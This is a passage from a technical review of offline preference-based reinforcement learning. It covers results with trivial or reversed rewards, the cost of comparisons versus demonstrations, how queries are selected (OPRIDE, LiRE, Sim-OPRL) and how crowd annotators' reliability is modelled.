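| Larger maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

On the hopping log, the average reward worked slightly better than the true one. In the larger maze, both constants lost about three-quarters of the return and left the policy worse than one that acts at random. The hopping log came from a policy half-trained to hop forward, so a robot that copies it makes some progress. The maze log records random trips, so copying it doesn't take the ball to any particular goal.

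The expert row is weaker evidence than it looks. With true rewards, the algorithm scored 4,096 on the medium-skill data but only 468 on the expert data, so it failed to learn from the better demonstrations. Shin and colleagues conclude that a trivial reward often leads to expert performance on expert data, but the trivial reward's score here, 511, is far below expert performance. Because the algorithm did badly on the expert data with both true and trivial rewards, the similar scores don't show that the reward is unimportant.

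### Why zero rewards lead to cloning

Advantage-weighted regression chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{G(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $G(s,a)$ is the logged return from that step onwards, $V(s)$ is the estimated return for the state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the algorithm favours better actions. If every reward is zero, $G$ and $V$ are also zero. The exponential is then $e^0 = 1$ for every action, which leaves only $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the quantity that behavioural cloning maximises. The score of a policy trained with zero rewards therefore mainly reflects how good the logged behaviour was.

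Implicit Q-learning uses similar weights to choose its policy, so zero rewards should turn it into cloning as well.

A nonzero constant reward has the same effect as a zero reward only if all trajectories are equally long. A hopping episode ends when the robot falls. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, an action followed by 50 more steps has a return of about 39, and one followed by 500 more steps has a return of about 99. The algorithm gives more weight to the second action, so it learns to avoid falling even though the reward is the same at every step. In Shin and colleagues' results, training with the average reward worked better than training with zero reward on all five hopping logs, as expected. On the HalfCheetah logs, where episodes don't end early, neither constant was consistently better.

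### Why pessimism keeps a policy inside the data

Cloning can't explain policies that do much better than the data. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) trained policies with three kinds of wrong reward: zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with their signs reversed. On the log from a medium-skill hopping robot, the logged trajectories averaged 44.3 and a cloned policy scored 53.3, on a scale where 100 matches an expert. ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, scored 94.0 with zeros and 91.5 with reversed rewards, even though the reversed rewards penalise the robot for staying upright and moving forward.

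The explanation is pessimism, which gives low values to actions with little data in the log. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the algorithm assigns a value of −200 to any situation outside the log. The worst policy that stays inside the log earns −1 on every step, for a total discounted value of −100. A policy that earns 1 on its first step and then leaves the log is worth $1 + 0.99 \times (-200) = -197$. The algorithm therefore prefers to stay inside the log, whatever rewards the data contains.

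Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. For the hopping robot, keeping to situations recorded in the log means staying upright, because recording stops when it falls. With reversed rewards, ATAC's policy stayed upright for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 in the log. With the true rewards, it averaged 808 steps.

Cloning lacks this long-term view, as Li and colleagues illustrate with a small grid world where the task is to reach a key without touching lava. Logged trajectories end early if they touch the lava but can continue indefinitely once they reach the key. A cloned policy fails because it copies one action at a time, regardless of whether the path soon ends. A pessimistic learner treats whatever follows the end of a short trajectory as unknown, so it prefers paths that continue, and those lead to the key. It learned the same successful policy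 from all three wrong rewards.

### What the theorem assumes

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0$$

where $\tilde r$ is the possibly wrong reward in the log, and the cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 for any state and action outside the data and 0 otherwise. In words, the algorithm collects as much of the recorded reward as it can without leaving the data.

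For the result to be any good at the true task, the theorem needs two further assumptions. The log must cover everything the best policy does, which means that the coverage ratio $C^*$ is finite. The log must also have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias. For every wrong reward under consideration, any policy $\pi$ that solves the problem above to within an error $\delta$ must satisfy

$$V^{\pi^*}_r - V^{\pi}_r \le \epsilon + O(\delta)$$

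where $r$ is the true reward, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\epsilon$ is small.

The second assumption matters most, because it is nearly the same as assuming that policies which stay in the data are good. Data from an optimal policy satisfies it completely, because the only way to stay inside such data is to act optimally. Logs in which longer trajectories are also better can satisfy it too. The maze log doesn't, because a ball can wander inside the data forever without going near the goal.

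Li and colleagues propose estimating the bias from the worst of the three policies trained on wrong rewards. But the estimate requires the policies' true returns, so an engineer with an unlabelled log can't use it to find out whether training on that log requires a reward.

### Tests with wrong rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, mainly on 15 locomotion logs from D4RL and 15 robot-arm logs. The table shows some of ATAC's locomotion scores.

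| Log | Average in log | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, medium skill | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopping, mixed training data | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium skill | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

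The learner in the last row reaches nearly expert level with any of the rewards, which addresses the weakness in Shin and colleagues' test.

The mixed hopping log contains many ways to stay upright, so the policy needs a reward to choose among them. Wrong rewards still beat cloning there but fell well short of the true reward. HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their quality. Wrong rewards did no better than cloning on the medium-skill log, and they cut the score by about half on the log that combines medium and expert behaviour.

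The robot-arm logs came mostly from a competent script with added noise. ATAC inserted a peg successfully 82% of the time with true rewards, 88% with zeros and 92% with reversed rewards, compared with 58% for cloning. It picked an object out of a bin 41% of the time with true rewards and 49% with zeros, but cloning succeeded 72% of the time. As with Shin and colleagues' expert row, the bin-picking result mostly reflects a weak learner.

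The way episodes ended still gave these experiments information about the task. In the robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues ended each episode at success and marked it as complete. They acknowledge that the original set-up, which has no such marker, doesn't generally produce a positive bias. For hopping and walking with wrong rewards, they removed the transitions in which the robot fell, because a policy could otherwise have stayed within the data by falling. Preparing data this way requires someone to know what success or failure looks like.

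They also tuned the algorithms separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, and kept the settings with the best true score. An engineer who has no reward can't do that without some other way of testing policies.

Some apparent failures with wrong rewards have another cause. On the medium-skill walking log, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with true rewards and 2.0 with zeros. But it scored 2.1 with true rewards after Li and colleagues removed the transitions where the walker falls, so their absence could explain the whole drop. Removing them also made implicit Q-learning do much worse on several logs, while ATAC was much less sensitive to the change. The case for a survival instinct is therefore strongest for algorithms like ATAC, but most of the preference studies use implicit Q-learning.

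If an algorithm tends to stick to behaviour covered by its data, choosing the data carefully can replace some of the work of designing a reward. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 tasks with safety limits by deleting every unsafe transition and training on the rest with the ordinary reward. ATAC stayed within the limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised safety method on each task. The same tendency can be harmful when the data contains bad behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that offline algorithms can pick up social biases from data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward may not easily remove them.

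### When the reward matters

A reward helps choose among the behaviours that a log makes possible, such as circling the maze in either direction, so it matters most when the log allows many behaviours. According to Shin and colleagues, this happens with highly varied data, such as the output of a random policy, and with data gathered for many tasks. The exploratory logs in the FB-PbRL tests are another example.

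The two approaches therefore call for different kinds of logged data. Varied data can make a learned reward more useful, but Li and colleagues point out that it can make the policy worse when no good reward is available.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced LiRE, built new robot-arm logs because policies trained on wrong rewards can do well on D4RL. Its main logs came from the training histories of learning programs, and a script provided the preference labels. When the task was to press a button from above, implicit Q-learning succeeded 88% of the time with true rewards. With 500 labels, it succeeded 10% of the time using the standard reward model and 67% using LiRE's. The log and the policy algorithm stayed the same, so the difference came from the reward. Earlier methods, including Preference Transformer and DPPO, rarely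 beat the standard model on these logs, although those two had reported gains over previous methods on D4RL.

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared learned and wrong rewards directly. Its two-stage method selects its own queries, and in this test it had ten per task. Each log contained 1,000 robot-arm trajectories. A noisy script produced 50 of them, and a version of the script that acted randomly 80% of the time produced the other 950. The table shows normalised returns.

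| Task | Zero | Random | Reversed | Learned with OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Push past a wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Push a coffee cup | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 26.6 |

The learned reward made a large difference for sweeping and almost none for pushing, where its lead of 1.6 points is smaller than the variation between runs. The reward still matters for pushing, since reversing it lowered the score to 4.6. In a separate test, OPRIDE's score on pushing rose to 84.0 with 100 queries, so ten were too few to improve much on all-zero rewards.

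Four other ways of learning a reward did worse than setting every reward to zero on the pushing, hammer and disassembly tasks, so in these cases the labels made the policy worse. On the pushing task, the four methods scored between 1.8 and 30.7. OPRIDE appears to have nearly doubled the best previous result there, but zero rewards also beat that result.

Yang and colleagues trained their policies with implicit Q-learning, which should amount to behavior cloning when every reward is zero. Yet on the pushing task they report a score of 1.2 for cloning and 57.5 for zero rewards. Until someone explains this gap, the near tie on that task is weak evidence that rewards are unnecessary.

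### A control for learned rewards

A good score on D4RL doesn't necessarily mean that a learned reward is good. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100, Shin and colleagues' learned rewards scored 93.5 in the small maze and 93.6 on the medium-skill hopping log. The better of the two constant rewards scores about 13 in the maze and 104 on the hopping log. The maze result is therefore good evidence for the learned reward, but the hopping result is no evidence for it, because a constant reward did better without any labels.

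Any study that claims success for a learned reward therefore needs to train a policy on the same data with a trivial reward. The run should use the same policy algorithm, tuning effort and treatment of episode endings. Zero is the natural first choice, but a non-zero constant is worth adding when episodes can end early, because it may show how much the policy can learn from episode length. Li and colleagues recommend testing random and reversed rewards too. The learned reward should get credit only for the improvement over these runs.

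Shin and colleagues used such runs to choose their benchmarks. They kept a task only if the true-reward result beat the best trivial result by at least about 20% of the range between the best and worst scores. Both mazes met this threshold, but none of the hopping logs did.

The control also affects how to read earlier results. In Li and colleagues' tests on the walking log that combines medium and expert data, cloning scored 103.0 and implicit Q-learning with zero rewards scored 106.2. The three reward models in Gao and colleagues' tests scored between 90.8 and 108.9 on the same kind of data, which is little evidence that the learned rewards helped. The mixed hopping data is more informative, since cloning scored only 26.7 there and all three reward models scored above 64. These comparisons are rough because the two groups used different code and prepared the data differently, so each study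 needs to run the control itself.

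## What comparisons and demonstrations cost

If a policy trained with zero rewards can't do the task, somebody has to supply information about it through comparisons or demonstrations. The total effort depends on how much work each one takes, how many are needed, how hard the offline data is to collect, and how much computation the method uses. Supporters of comparisons usually emphasize the first factor, because judging two clips takes less effort than performing the task. But a method that reduces one of these often increases another.

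### The log

A hospital already has its treatment records, so a project there can get its log with almost no extra work. In other cases somebody has to collect the log, and benchmarks tend to obscure that work. Each log in the main FB-PbRL tests held five million transitions before anyone compared any segments. The smaller pen-turning log consists of 25 human demonstrations, so comparing segments from it adds to the work of giving demonstrations rather than replacing it.

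A poor log also makes comparisons less efficient. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that the number of comparisons needed grows roughly as

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable shortfall from the best policy's return, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The shortfall $\epsilon_T$ comes only from gaps in the log and would remain even with the true reward. Suppose returns run from 0 to 100 and the engineer will accept a loss of 20 points. If the gaps account for 10 of those points, errors in the learned reward can account for the other 10. If the gaps account for 15, only 5 are left for those errors, and the task takes four times as many comparisons.

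In a small test problem, Pace and colleagues found the same pattern when they shrank the log or took it from a worse policy. A log from a perfect policy was an exception, because it had so little variety that the reward model learned little from comparisons.

### Human time

The best-known timings are still those of Christiano and colleagues, who reported in 2017 that each comparison took three to five seconds. They give the total human time as fifteen minutes to five hours in their introduction, but as thirty minutes to five hours in their account of the experiments.

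The number of comparisons can be a poor guide to the time they take. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier researchers who had asked people to compare whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time, because their short clips were much quicker to judge. A method that halves the number of comparisons by showing longer clips may therefore save no time.

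There is less evidence on how much effort demonstrations take relative to comparisons. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) and *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeat the usual arguments that comparisons are easier to give, but those arguments don't measure the difference. None of the offline experiments discussed so far gave people equal time for demonstrations and comparisons and then tested the resulting policies.

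Whether comparisons are faster to collect than demonstrations depends on the missing measurement, the time per demonstration. As a rough estimate, if a demonstration takes 30 seconds, including the time to put the objects back, the 200 that Mandlekar and colleagues collected from one skilled operator would take 100 minutes. At four seconds each, 1,500 comparisons would take the same time. Kim and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset, so comparisons seem faster to collect on this assumption. But if a demonstration takes only five seconds, 200 of them take about as long as 250 comparisons, and comparisons may no longer be faster.

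A proper test would give the people making comparisons and the people giving demonstrations the same hours, the same offline data and the same final task. It would count the time they spend on training, resetting the scene and making recordings they throw away.

### How much one answer can tell

A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information, so ten choices can distinguish at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible reward functions. A choice that the program can already predict with 90% confidence conveys less than half a bit on average. If annotators can also call a tie, the limit rises to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits per answer.

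A demonstration contains an action for every step. In a task with four possible moves, 100 steps could convey up to 200 bits. The real figure is much lower because moves are mostly predictable from earlier ones; for example, someone who has started down a corridor will probably keep going.

Comparisons and demonstrations provide different kinds of information, so counting bits doesn't show which is cheaper. Much of a demonstration shows how to do the task, such as how hard to push the ball before a corner. When a good log already contains that information, the few bits in comparisons can go toward specifying what people want.

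### Choosing questions by disagreement

The bit limit also suggests a way to save human time, which is to avoid questions whose answers the program can guess. Shin and colleagues train seven reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point. The models tend to agree about familiar behaviour and differ elsewhere. For each candidate pair, let $p$ be the fraction of models that prefer the first segment. The program scores the pair by its disagreement,

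$$p(1-p)$$

and shows the annotator the pair with the highest score.

If all seven models rate the first segment higher, the score is $1 \times 0 = 0$. If six do and one doesn't, the score is $6/7 \times 1/7$, or about 0.12. A split of four to three gives $4/7 \times 3/7$, or about 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25. The program selects the last pair for labeling because the label will contradict at least three of the models.

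Counting votes ignores how confident the models are. In a four-to-three split, each model might be 95% sure of its choice, or it might be only 51% sure because the two segments are almost equally good. The disagreement score is the same in both cases. Shin and colleagues also tested expected information gain, which tells them apart:

$$I = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y \mid \theta)\big]$$

$Y$ is the annotator's answer, $\theta$ is one of the reward models, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty of the models' average prediction, and the second is the average of their individual uncertainties. When each model is 95% sure but they split four to three, the first term is 0.99 and the second is 0.29, for a gain of 0.70 bits. When each is only 51% sure, with the same split, both terms are almost 1 and the gain is less than a thousandth of a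 bit.

Shin and colleagues tested both scores, and a method that picked pairs at random, on the five tasks where constant rewards had worked badly. The table shows average returns over three runs, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100.

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Larger maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
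| HalfCheetah, random log | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

The paper's discussion says that disagreement beat random pairs on all five tasks, but in its results for merging traffic, random pairs scored higher, at 110.1 against 89.0 for disagreement.

The other gains are also less secure than they look. Shin and colleagues repeated the analysis with an average that gives the middle of the three runs two-thirds of the weight. With this average, the lead over random pairs in the larger maze shrank from 14.8 points to 0.8, so most of it came from an unusually good or bad run. In the kitchen, disagreement overtook information gain, 138.5 to 102.8.

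Choosing comparisons by how much the reward models disagree also requires some initial labels. In tests on HalfCheetah, this method helped most when the program began with 50 random comparisons. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 were too few to estimate the models' uncertainty, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model without careful selection. Christiano and colleagues had already found that the method made performance worse on some tasks.

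A small label count can also understate human effort. In the user study, the reward model used only 15 of the 600 answers people had given. Shin and colleagues collected all 600 in advance because retraining seven networks after each answer would have kept the participants waiting. Choosing the 15 at random worked slightly better than choosing them by disagreement among the networks when each participant's answers were used separately, and the two methods tied on the pooled answers. Shin and colleagues think that selection by disagreement needs a larger pool, such as the whole log.

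### Asking about good behaviour

A more accurate reward model doesn't always lead to a better policy. After ten rounds of questions in the larger maze, models trained with information gain correctly predicted 82% of preferences on held-out pairs, compared with 78% for disagreement. But the policy from information gain scored 71.0, compared with 86.4 for disagreement. Some of the information-gain models' accuracy may have been on parts of the maze that a good policy would never visit.

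Yang and colleagues designed OPRIDE to avoid wasting queries on actions that no sensible policy would take. In their example, two actions lead to a dead end and have very uncertain immediate rewards, while two others lead to a valuable state and have known immediate rewards. A program designed to learn the reward function will query the dead-end actions because their rewards are uncertain.

OPRIDE trains two reward models on different random samples of the answers. It then uses implicit Q-learning to train a value function for each, so that the estimates include what happens after a segment ends. For two trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the program scores the question by

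$$\Big|\big(V_1(\tau_1)-V_2(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_1(\tau_2)-V_2(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two value functions. Suppose $V_1$ gives the trajectories values of 10 and 4, and $V_2$ gives them 5 and 7. The score is $|5-(-3)| = 8$. The two functions favour different trajectories, so an answer will help to decide between them. Now suppose $V_1$ gives 10 and 9 while $V_2$ gives 5 and 4. The functions still disagree about both values, but each puts the first trajectory ahead by 1. The score is zero, and the annotator doesn't see that pair.

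With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE's reported average was 65.3 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, although its ten printed scores average 67.3. Shin and colleagues' method averaged 30.4. The closest competitor, Information Directed Reward Learning, which also picks questions for what they reveal about the best policy, averaged 57.0. On a lever-pulling task, OPRIDE scored 51.8, lower than the 63.2 for Shin and colleagues' method.

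OPRIDE also changes how the policy trains, so those averages don't isolate the effect of better questions. A separate test kept the policy training the same and varied only the choice of questions.

| Task | Random | Disagreement | Value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Press a button past a wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Close a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
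| Close a tap | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Insert a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reach a point | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Choosing questions by disagreement was no better on average than choosing them at random, while choosing them by value differences added about 25 points. Most of that gain came from the peg-insertion and sweeping tasks. On the reaching and button tasks, how the questions were chosen made little difference.

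Ten comparisons is oddly few if people answer each one in seconds. When Yang and colleagues raised the number to 30, OPRIDE's score on the hammer task rose from 50.3 to 79.1. Another 70 comparisons added less than one point. At four seconds each, the first 20 extra answers would take 80 seconds. Training the reward models and the policy took about an hour on one graphics card, so saving those 80 seconds makes little sense unless the annotator's time is exceptionally expensive.

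Yang and colleagues collected many more comparisons in their experiment with real people. Fifteen experienced gamers each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games, or 750 per game. OPRIDE had the highest score in every game. In Breakout it scored 256.7, compared with 153.7 for Information Directed Reward Learning and 125.9 for Shin and colleagues' method.

### Ranked lists

LiRE saves comparisons by building ranked lists of segments. If an annotator's answers are consistent, preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C, so the annotator doesn't have to compare A with C. To place a new segment in a ranked list, the annotator compares it with the middle one, which rules out half the list, and then repeats this with the remaining half. Sorting 64 segments this way takes at most 321 comparisons, but the finished list ranks all 2,016 pairs.

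The implied labels give the reward model far more pairs to train on, but they add no information beyond the 321 answers. One wrong answer early in the search can also put a segment in the wrong half of the list and produce dozens of wrong labels.

In Yang and colleagues' tests on the same ten Meta-World tasks, LiRE averages 60.5, about 7 points below OPRIDE but about twice the average for Preference Transformer with random pairs. LiRE outscored OPRIDE at soccer, 54.2 to 45.4. Its lists depend on comparing the same segments repeatedly, so it works best when the program can choose which segments to compare. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* attributes LiRE's very low scores on the pen datasets, where the comparisons already existed, to this dependence.

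### Comparing simulated behaviour

All of these methods show people recorded segments, so they can't collect feedback on a promising plan that nobody has tried from start to finish. Pace and colleagues' Sim-OPRL builds such plans from the recorded data.

1. Several neural networks learn from the log to predict the next state after each action.
2. Several reward models learn from the answers collected so far.
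3. For each reward model, the program trains a policy inside the learned simulation. It subtracts a penalty wherever the networks that predict the next state disagree.
4. The program runs these policies in the simulation and finds the two trajectories whose comparison the reward models disagree about most. A person compares them, and the process repeats.

The method favors cases where people's preferences are uncertain, but penalizes those where its predictions of what will happen are unreliable. Pace and colleagues found that removing this penalty made the results worse in a small test problem.

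The table gives the average number of comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. The last column is for a method that can try its policies in the real environment, which isn't possible with only a log.

| Task | Recorded, most uncertain pairs | Simulated, Sim-OPRL | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-shaped test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
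| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random log | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Treating simulated sepsis patients | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Needing fewer comparisons on the sepsis task could matter in practice, because the annotators would be clinicians comparing whole courses of treatment. If each comparison took a minute, the total time would fall from 10.7 hours to 3.8. Pace and colleagues note that hospitals restrict access to patient data, so showing clinicians invented patients may be more acceptable than showing them real records. But a clinician may need longer to judge an invented patient, especially if errors in the learned simulation make the patient's response implausible.

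### Paying with computing time

When a program chooses each question after the previous answer, the annotator has to wait while it updates, and label counts don't include that time. Biyik and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study complained about the speed of such a system. Several people also can't work at once, since each question depends on all the previous answers.

To reduce waiting, Biyik and colleagues choose questions in batches. The highest-scoring pairs may be nearly identical, in which case the answer to one would make the others redundant. They therefore select each batch with a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets of informative but dissimilar items. Larger batches mean less waiting, but the program must choose every question in a batch before seeing any of the answers, so people may have to answer more questions in total.

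FB-PbRL needs fewer labels because it does more computing in advance, during pre-training on the unlabelled log. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* cut the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 on four tasks with a four-legged robot, and performance fell by only about 10%. A script supplied the labels, but a person taking four seconds per comparison would save two hours. The method needs a large exploratory log and 20 hours of pre-training. On the walking robot, it then took about an hour of fine-tuning to overtake the best competing method. FB-PbRL makes most sense for someone who wants many behaviours from the same robot.

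Cloning avoids most of this expense, because one ordinary supervised training run can produce a policy once the demonstrations exist.

### Labels without new annotators

Wang and colleagues try to avoid collecting any human labels for a new task by reusing comparisons from related ones. People who judge robot arms tend to prefer direct movements and steady handling whether the robot is opening a door or closing a drawer. Their system, PrefO2O, usually learns from two or three earlier tasks, with 100 human comparisons for each.

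A neural network first turns each segment into a short vector. The difference between two vectors describes how the segments in a pair differ, and a second network compresses this difference further. For a new task, the program uses optimal transport to match unlabelled pairs with labelled ones from the earlier tasks, based on similar patterns of distances within each group. Each new pair then gets its label from a weighted vote among its matches.

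Suppose matches that favour the first segment carry 60% of the weight, those that favour the second carry 30%, and ties carry 10%. The new label favours the first segment, with a confidence of 0.6. The program lowers that confidence if the pair looks unlike anything in the earlier tasks, so doubtful labels have less influence on the reward model.

In simulation, PrefO2O matched or beat methods that had preference labels from the true reward. When the earlier tasks used a different robot, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also tested policies on a real robot arm, with ten trials per task. PrefO2O stacked cubes in seven trials and moved an object into a container in six. PEARL, an earlier transfer method, succeeded twice at stacking and once at moving the object.

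However, PrefO2O can't work from a fixed log alone. It needs no human labels for the new task, but the policy has to practise that task while the reward model adapts. It may also save little human time, since 100 new comparisons at four seconds each take less than seven minutes. Transfer saves more time when each comparison takes an expert several minutes, or when an engineer has dozens of related tasks.

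PrefO2O still relies on people to judge the earlier tasks and on an engineer to decide which tasks are related. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if the new task depends on a quality that none of the earlier ones involved. For instance, comparisons about opening doors smoothly probably wouldn't teach a robot to keep a cup upright.

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can also compare pictures of the robot's behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested one such method, RL-VLM-F, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its labels were less accurate than PrefO2O's, and they suggest that GPT-4o judged whether a movement looked plausible and missed details that mattered to the task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

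Wang and colleagues also report that RL-VLM-F's accuracy fell sharply when the earlier tasks used a different robot. This is puzzling because RL-VLM-F doesn't use the earlier tasks, so changing them shouldn't affect its labels. Until someone explains the drop, it is weak evidence against vision-language models.

Machine-made labels still depend on a person to describe the goal and mention everything that matters. Somebody also has to check the labels. Wang and colleagues checked theirs with a script that reads the true reward. An engineer with an unlabelled log doesn't have that reward, and would need at least some human comparisons to find out whether the model's judgments match what people want.

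## How skilled the people giving the data must be

If people can judge a task they couldn't perform, an engineer can hire many of them online and needs far fewer experts. Zhang and Kashima base much of their case for comparisons on this idea. They expect people to judge a robot or a game-playing program much as a sports fan judges a professional's moves.

Judging a match is easy for most fans, though, because they know the rules, have watched many matches and can see from the score who is winning. The argument also assumes that demonstrations must be close to optimal, but Mandlekar and colleagues trained a policy to imitate demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill, and it moved a can successfully every time. Most people can move a can, so judging has a clearer advantage when hardly anyone could control the robot, as with the one-legged hopper that Christiano and colleagues taught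 to do backflips.

### When judging takes expertise

Comparing clips takes more skill when they don't show the consequences of the actions. Anyone can see whether a ball is getting closer to the exit of a maze, but few people could look at two patients' records and say which treatment was better, since a drug may improve blood pressure today and damage the kidneys next week. The annotators would have to be clinicians, who could also demonstrate the treatment, so asking for comparisons instead of demonstrations would do little to reduce the skill required.

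Important details can also be hard to see. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm playing football. The ball is barely visible in the picture, so an annotator may overlook it.

If two segments are almost equally good, even an expert is close to guessing which is better. Annotators can label the pair a tie, but Li, Kethireddy and Das doubt that non-experts reliably notice when two segments are equivalent. These mistakes may do little harm, because ranking two nearly equal segments in the wrong order changes the learned reward only slightly.

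Expertise doesn't help when annotators want different things. If one person wants a hopping robot to go fast and another wants it to jump high, their answers will conflict even if both judge perfectly. Many methods for combining answers ignore this possibility. For example, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable people are when they compare language models' responses. It assumes that every comparison has one true preference, so it can't distinguish an annotator with an unusual goal from a careless one.

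### Estimating who is reliable

Zhang and Kashima expect a crowd to make many mistakes, from lack of either ability or effort. They start from Crowd-BT, a model that Chen and colleagues published in 2013, which gives each annotator $w$ a reliability $\alpha_w$. This is the probability that the annotator prefers the better segment. If $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that segment $\sigma^1$ is better than $\sigma^0$, the probability that annotator $w$ says so is

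$$P_w(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \alpha_w\, p + (1-\alpha_w)(1-p)$$

The first term covers the case where $\sigma^1$ is better and the annotator gets it right, and the second covers the case where $\sigma^0$ is better and the annotator gets it wrong. With a reliability of 0.7 and $p = 0.9$, the label favours $\sigma^1$ with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$. At a reliability of 0.5, this probability is always 0.5, so the annotator's labels carry no information. An annotator with a reliability of 0.3 is useful again, because the program can learn to reverse their labels.

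The formula also limits the damage from a wrong label. Suppose the reward model gives $\sigma^1$ a 99.9% probability of being better, but the annotator picks $\sigma^0$. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the loss is 6.9 and the gradient on the rewards is large. If the annotator's reliability is 0.7, the loss is only 1.2 and the gradient is close to zero, because the formula allows a 30% chance that the annotator made a mistake.

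The program isn't given each person's reliability. It learns the reliabilities and the reward together, and lowers $\alpha_w$ for people whose answers often contradict a reward that fits most other people's answers. However, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities if we reverse the reward and replace every $\alpha_w$ with $1-\alpha_w$, so we can't tell from the labels alone whether the crowd is mostly right about one goal or mostly wrong about the opposite one. Zhang and Kashima begin training as though 99% of labels were correct, which in practice leads the program to treat the crowd as mostly right.

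They think one fixed reliability per person is too crude, because some pairs are harder than others and because it ignores what other people said about the same pair. Their own model, Deep Crowd-BT, keeps the formula but estimates a separate reliability $\alpha_i$ for each label. A small neural network calculates it from three inputs:

- The annotator's identity, which the program represents as a learned vector.
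- The other labels on the same pair. The program groups the people who gave them by their answer and averages the vectors in each group.
- The reward model's current estimate of $p$, which indicates how hard the pair is.

For example, suppose a trustworthy annotator says the first segment is worse, a second person says it is better, and a third calls the pair a tie. The network can learn that the tie is more believable than the second person's answer. Similarly, a tie is less believable when the reward model scores one segment much higher than the other.

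After the initial phase, training alternates between updating the reward with the reliabilities fixed and updating the reliabilities with the reward fixed. This risks circular reasoning, because if the reward model makes an early mistake, the labels that would correct it may look unreliable and the program may ignore them.

### A simulated crowd playing Atari

Zhang and Kashima tested Deep Crowd-BT on their clips from the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest, Enduro and BeamRider. Each of the 2,500 simulated annotators had an accuracy drawn from a Beta(7, 3) distribution, which has a mean of 0.7 and mostly gives values between about 0.55 and 0.85. Ties were allowed, so each question had three possible answers, and an annotator who answered wrongly picked one of the two incorrect ones at random.

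Each annotator labelled at most 20 pairs, and each pair received at most ten labels. Twenty labels are too few to estimate one person's accuracy precisely. Even with all the correct answers, the program's estimate for a typical annotator would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. This is a good reason to use other people's labels on the same pair.

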